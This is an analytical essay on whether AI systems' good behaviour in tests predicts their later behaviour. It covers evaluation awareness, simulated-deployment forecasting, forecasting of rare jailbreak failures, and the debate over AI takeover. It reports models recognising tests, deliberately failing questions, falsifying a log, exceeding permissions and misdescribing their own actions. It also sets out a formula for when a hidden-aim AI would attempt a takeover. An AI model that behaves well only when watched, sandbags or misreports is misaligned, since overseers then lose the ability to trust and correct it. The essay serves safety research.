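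Adding recent data is safer than discarding old data. In the airline flight experiment, some coding agents broke the rules by training on the answers in the evaluation set. Their programs still did well on flights from the following year, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* suggests that the gain was real and came from using more recent data.

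## Whether an AI system's good behaviour so far predicts its behaviour later

Methods such as walk-forward tests and testing on held-out hospitals rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. A digit classifier does behave the same way, but a modern language model can often distinguish a test from real use and may act differently as a result. New models also have abilities that earlier ones lacked, and developers give them wider permissions, such as working on a company's computers for days without supervision. The good behaviour of earlier models is weak evidence of how new ones will behave in situations the earlier ones never encountered.

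### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, noticed that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, traces the habit to a stage of training that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

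Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − r) × p.

With p = 10%, the measured rate is 9.8% when r is 2% and 7.9% when r is 20.6%. A developer who compared these two versions would think misbehaviour had fallen by about a fifth, though its rate in real use had not changed. If r reached 99%, the measured rate would be 0.1%.

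Real models are less consistent than this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked metagaming, their broader term for any reasoning about graders or monitoring that aren't part of the test's scenario. The table shows how two of o3's results changed between the end of its ability training and its release.

| What the test looks for | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to hide a breach of a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
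| Deliberately failing questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the second test, o3 learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as preventing its release. Thinking about the purpose of that test may have made its behaviour worse, so awareness can bias a score in either direction. Despite the apparent success in the first row, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether later training had taught o3 to behave well or only to stop writing down its thoughts about monitoring. The 20.6% figure has the same weakness because it includes only the recognition that o3 put into words.

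The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that the danger of a model behaving well only when it recognises a test is smaller than it seems, because a model may recognise most tests but not all. A model that recognised 99% of 10,000 tests would still mistake 100 for real use, and misbehaving in a tenth of those would expose it about ten times. A cautious model could avoid this by misbehaving only when it was sure it was in real use, so the danger depends on how often a model can be sure.

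### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
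3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed automatic grader. The result is a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same grader on real replies and compare.

To see how recognisable these tests were, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. A model that misbehaved whenever it judged a situation to be real would therefore look almost perfect on the traditional tests, but would misbehave about as often in the simulation as with real users. GPT-5.2 made these judgements only because the researchers asked it to, and it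 reasoned about graders or monitoring in only 0.12% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with those later observed for the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across 60 pairs of rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Much of this correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of about 0.87, so by this measure assuming no change did almost as well as forecasting.

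The method was more useful for predicting changes. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts. The table shows some of the simulation's successes and failures for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
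|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The results gave some support to a second hypothesis, that their forecasts would be more accurate than those from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected some of the figures after seeing the outcomes and don't treat this as confirmation. They had also improved the simulation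 after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results. The original forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

Most of the large errors had a cause that engineers may be able to fix. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users were asking. The largest errors remained, so they came from the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with a different system from the one that produces real replies, which they say they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

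Tools are harder to simulate when a model works on its own, because its actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, with aids such as a copy of the relevant code. They then gave a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

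People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

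### Forecasting rare failures

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the simulation finds no failures, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of prompts by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

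A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. Extreme-value theory, which also supplied the formula for the best of many worthless strategies, suggests that for large n a transformed version of Q(n) often lies on a straight line:

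−ln(−ln Q(n)) = (ln n − d)/c.

The researchers estimate c and d from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test, then extend the line to larger values of n. If the line is right, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | −ln Q | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
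| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but could still forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to make Anthropic's models explain how to produce the substance. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

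The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers on average, a factor of about 3,000. These errors mostly matter less than they seem to, because they concern tiny probabilities. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

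The forecasts apply only to larger numbers of the same kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but they point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new purposes for it. The measured probabilities also come from one model with one set of tools, so the line doesn't forecast how its successor will behave.

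### Two cases at OpenAI in 2026

A new ability can make an old set of tests inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods sometimes went beyond its instructions and permissions when some of the company's staff began using it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, so their behaviour gave little indication of what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, a weakness that a short test can't reveal.

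OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these incidents, so the replay was close to an in-sample test. OpenAI also saw no serious repetition in several weeks of renewed use, which is better evidence, though the period is short.

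OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in September raised safety concerns. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised and did not always describe its own actions accurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it had improved in one respect, giving up less often on difficult tasks. Persistence had also contributed to the long-running model's failures, so the same training may have produced both the improvement and the problem.

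A bad result like this is stronger evidence than a good one would have been. A model that recognises tests may behave well in them and badly elsewhere, but it has less reason to do the opposite, except in unusual tests such as the one that penalised o3 for a high score. The GPT-6.1 case shows that tests can detect faults that a model doesn't hide, but not how often they miss hidden ones. No one will learn how accurate the warning was, because OpenAI did not release the model. Investors have the same problem with strategies that banks test and reject.

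### The before-and-after argument

In both cases people could observe the failure and correct it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will stop being possible. They divide AI development into a period before AI systems could kill everyone or resist correction, and a period after. In the second period, developers will have to rely on methods they could test only in the first. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, they compare this to judging whether a colleague would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, and the test never gives him the option of ordering an army to intimidate a parliament.

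Developers could test a weaker AI by tricking it into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one too capable to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes, but only with a well-understood theory. Even a good theory can fail outside the conditions that produced its evidence. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, with only small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would be badly wrong for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

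The alignment researcher Boaz Barak gives the main counterargument in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He expects AI abilities to keep growing continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times, so no single moment will separate before from after. In his version of the analogy, the colleague works as an intern, then a manager, then the real mayor of a town and later the governor of a province. Many successive versions of him do these jobs, with real consequences. For the final disaster to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see increasingly serious failures along the way. They would also have better AI tools for defence and research at each stage. He accepts that people might explain the failures away,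 but says they would then have wasted many chances to respond.

Gradual growth in ability doesn't guarantee gradual change in behaviour, however. Suppose an AI with hidden aims would gain G from taking power and lose C from a failed attempt. If its chance of success is q, an attempt is worthwhile on average only when

qG > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(G + C).

If C is nine times G, the threshold is 90%. While q rises smoothly from 1% to 89%, the AI behaves perfectly, and its record is identical to that of an AI with no such aims. By Bayes' theorem, that record can't help us tell which of the two AIs we have.

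The same formula also supports Barak's view. If C is a ninth of G, the threshold is 10%, and most attempts near that threshold would fail visibly. An AI that overestimated its chances would also act too early. Whether warnings come first therefore depends on how patient AI systems are and how well they judge their own chances, and these traits could vary between models.

Replies to Barak's post describe how the warnings might still fail to help. One commenter supposes that AI systems can reliably hide their aims above some level of ability, but can seize power only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only systems below the first level, which hide their aims badly and might differ in important ways from systems that hide them well. Others worry that if developers train away each failure they observe, only failures they can't observe will remain. In *Will there be warning shots?*,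 another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will get used to escape attempts as these gradually become more competent.

### How large a step would break the chain

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. One reply to Barak argues that developers must move from conditions where people can learn from a failure to conditions where a failure "kills the observer", even if they get there gradually. The disagreement is about whether the last step differs so much from earlier ones that evidence from those steps no longer applies. Another commenter points out that a difference in conditions isn't enough to show that the evidence fails to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

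Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 5% chance that methods which worked before will fail. The chance of at least one failure is about 40%. But if people can recover from a failure at any of the first nine steps, only a failure at the tenth could be fatal. The chance of that is 5%, and what people learned earlier might reduce it further. Barak's argument depends on the tenth step resembling the other nine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the tenth step to be far riskier, because it is the first at which an AI could gain from betraying people and expect to succeed.

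OpenAI's results show that the size of the change from one model to the next matters even when the stakes are much lower. GPT-5.2's behaviour predicted GPT-5.4's well in ordinary chats, where users did much the same things with both models. But the move to a model that worked alone for long periods caused the existing tests to miss important failures. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Barak could fairly reply that these failures were visible, limited and correctable, as he would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that OpenAI recovered only because the model was not powerful enough to prevent the recovery.

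Developers could measure this more systematically by publishing forecasts of misbehaviour before each increase in a model's abilities or permissions. If the forecast errors stayed small for the largest increases, Barak's view would gain support. If the errors grew quickly with the size of the increase, a clean record would justify only small further increases. Either result would come only from systems that people could shut down, so it might not hold for systems they couldn't.

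Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change his opponents' expectations. A commenter suggested either failure rates close to zero on today's safety tests or a complete explanation of the workings of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Published rates of misbehaviour are not falling steadily towards zero. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools in about 0.2% of replies, three times as often as GPT-5.2, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.
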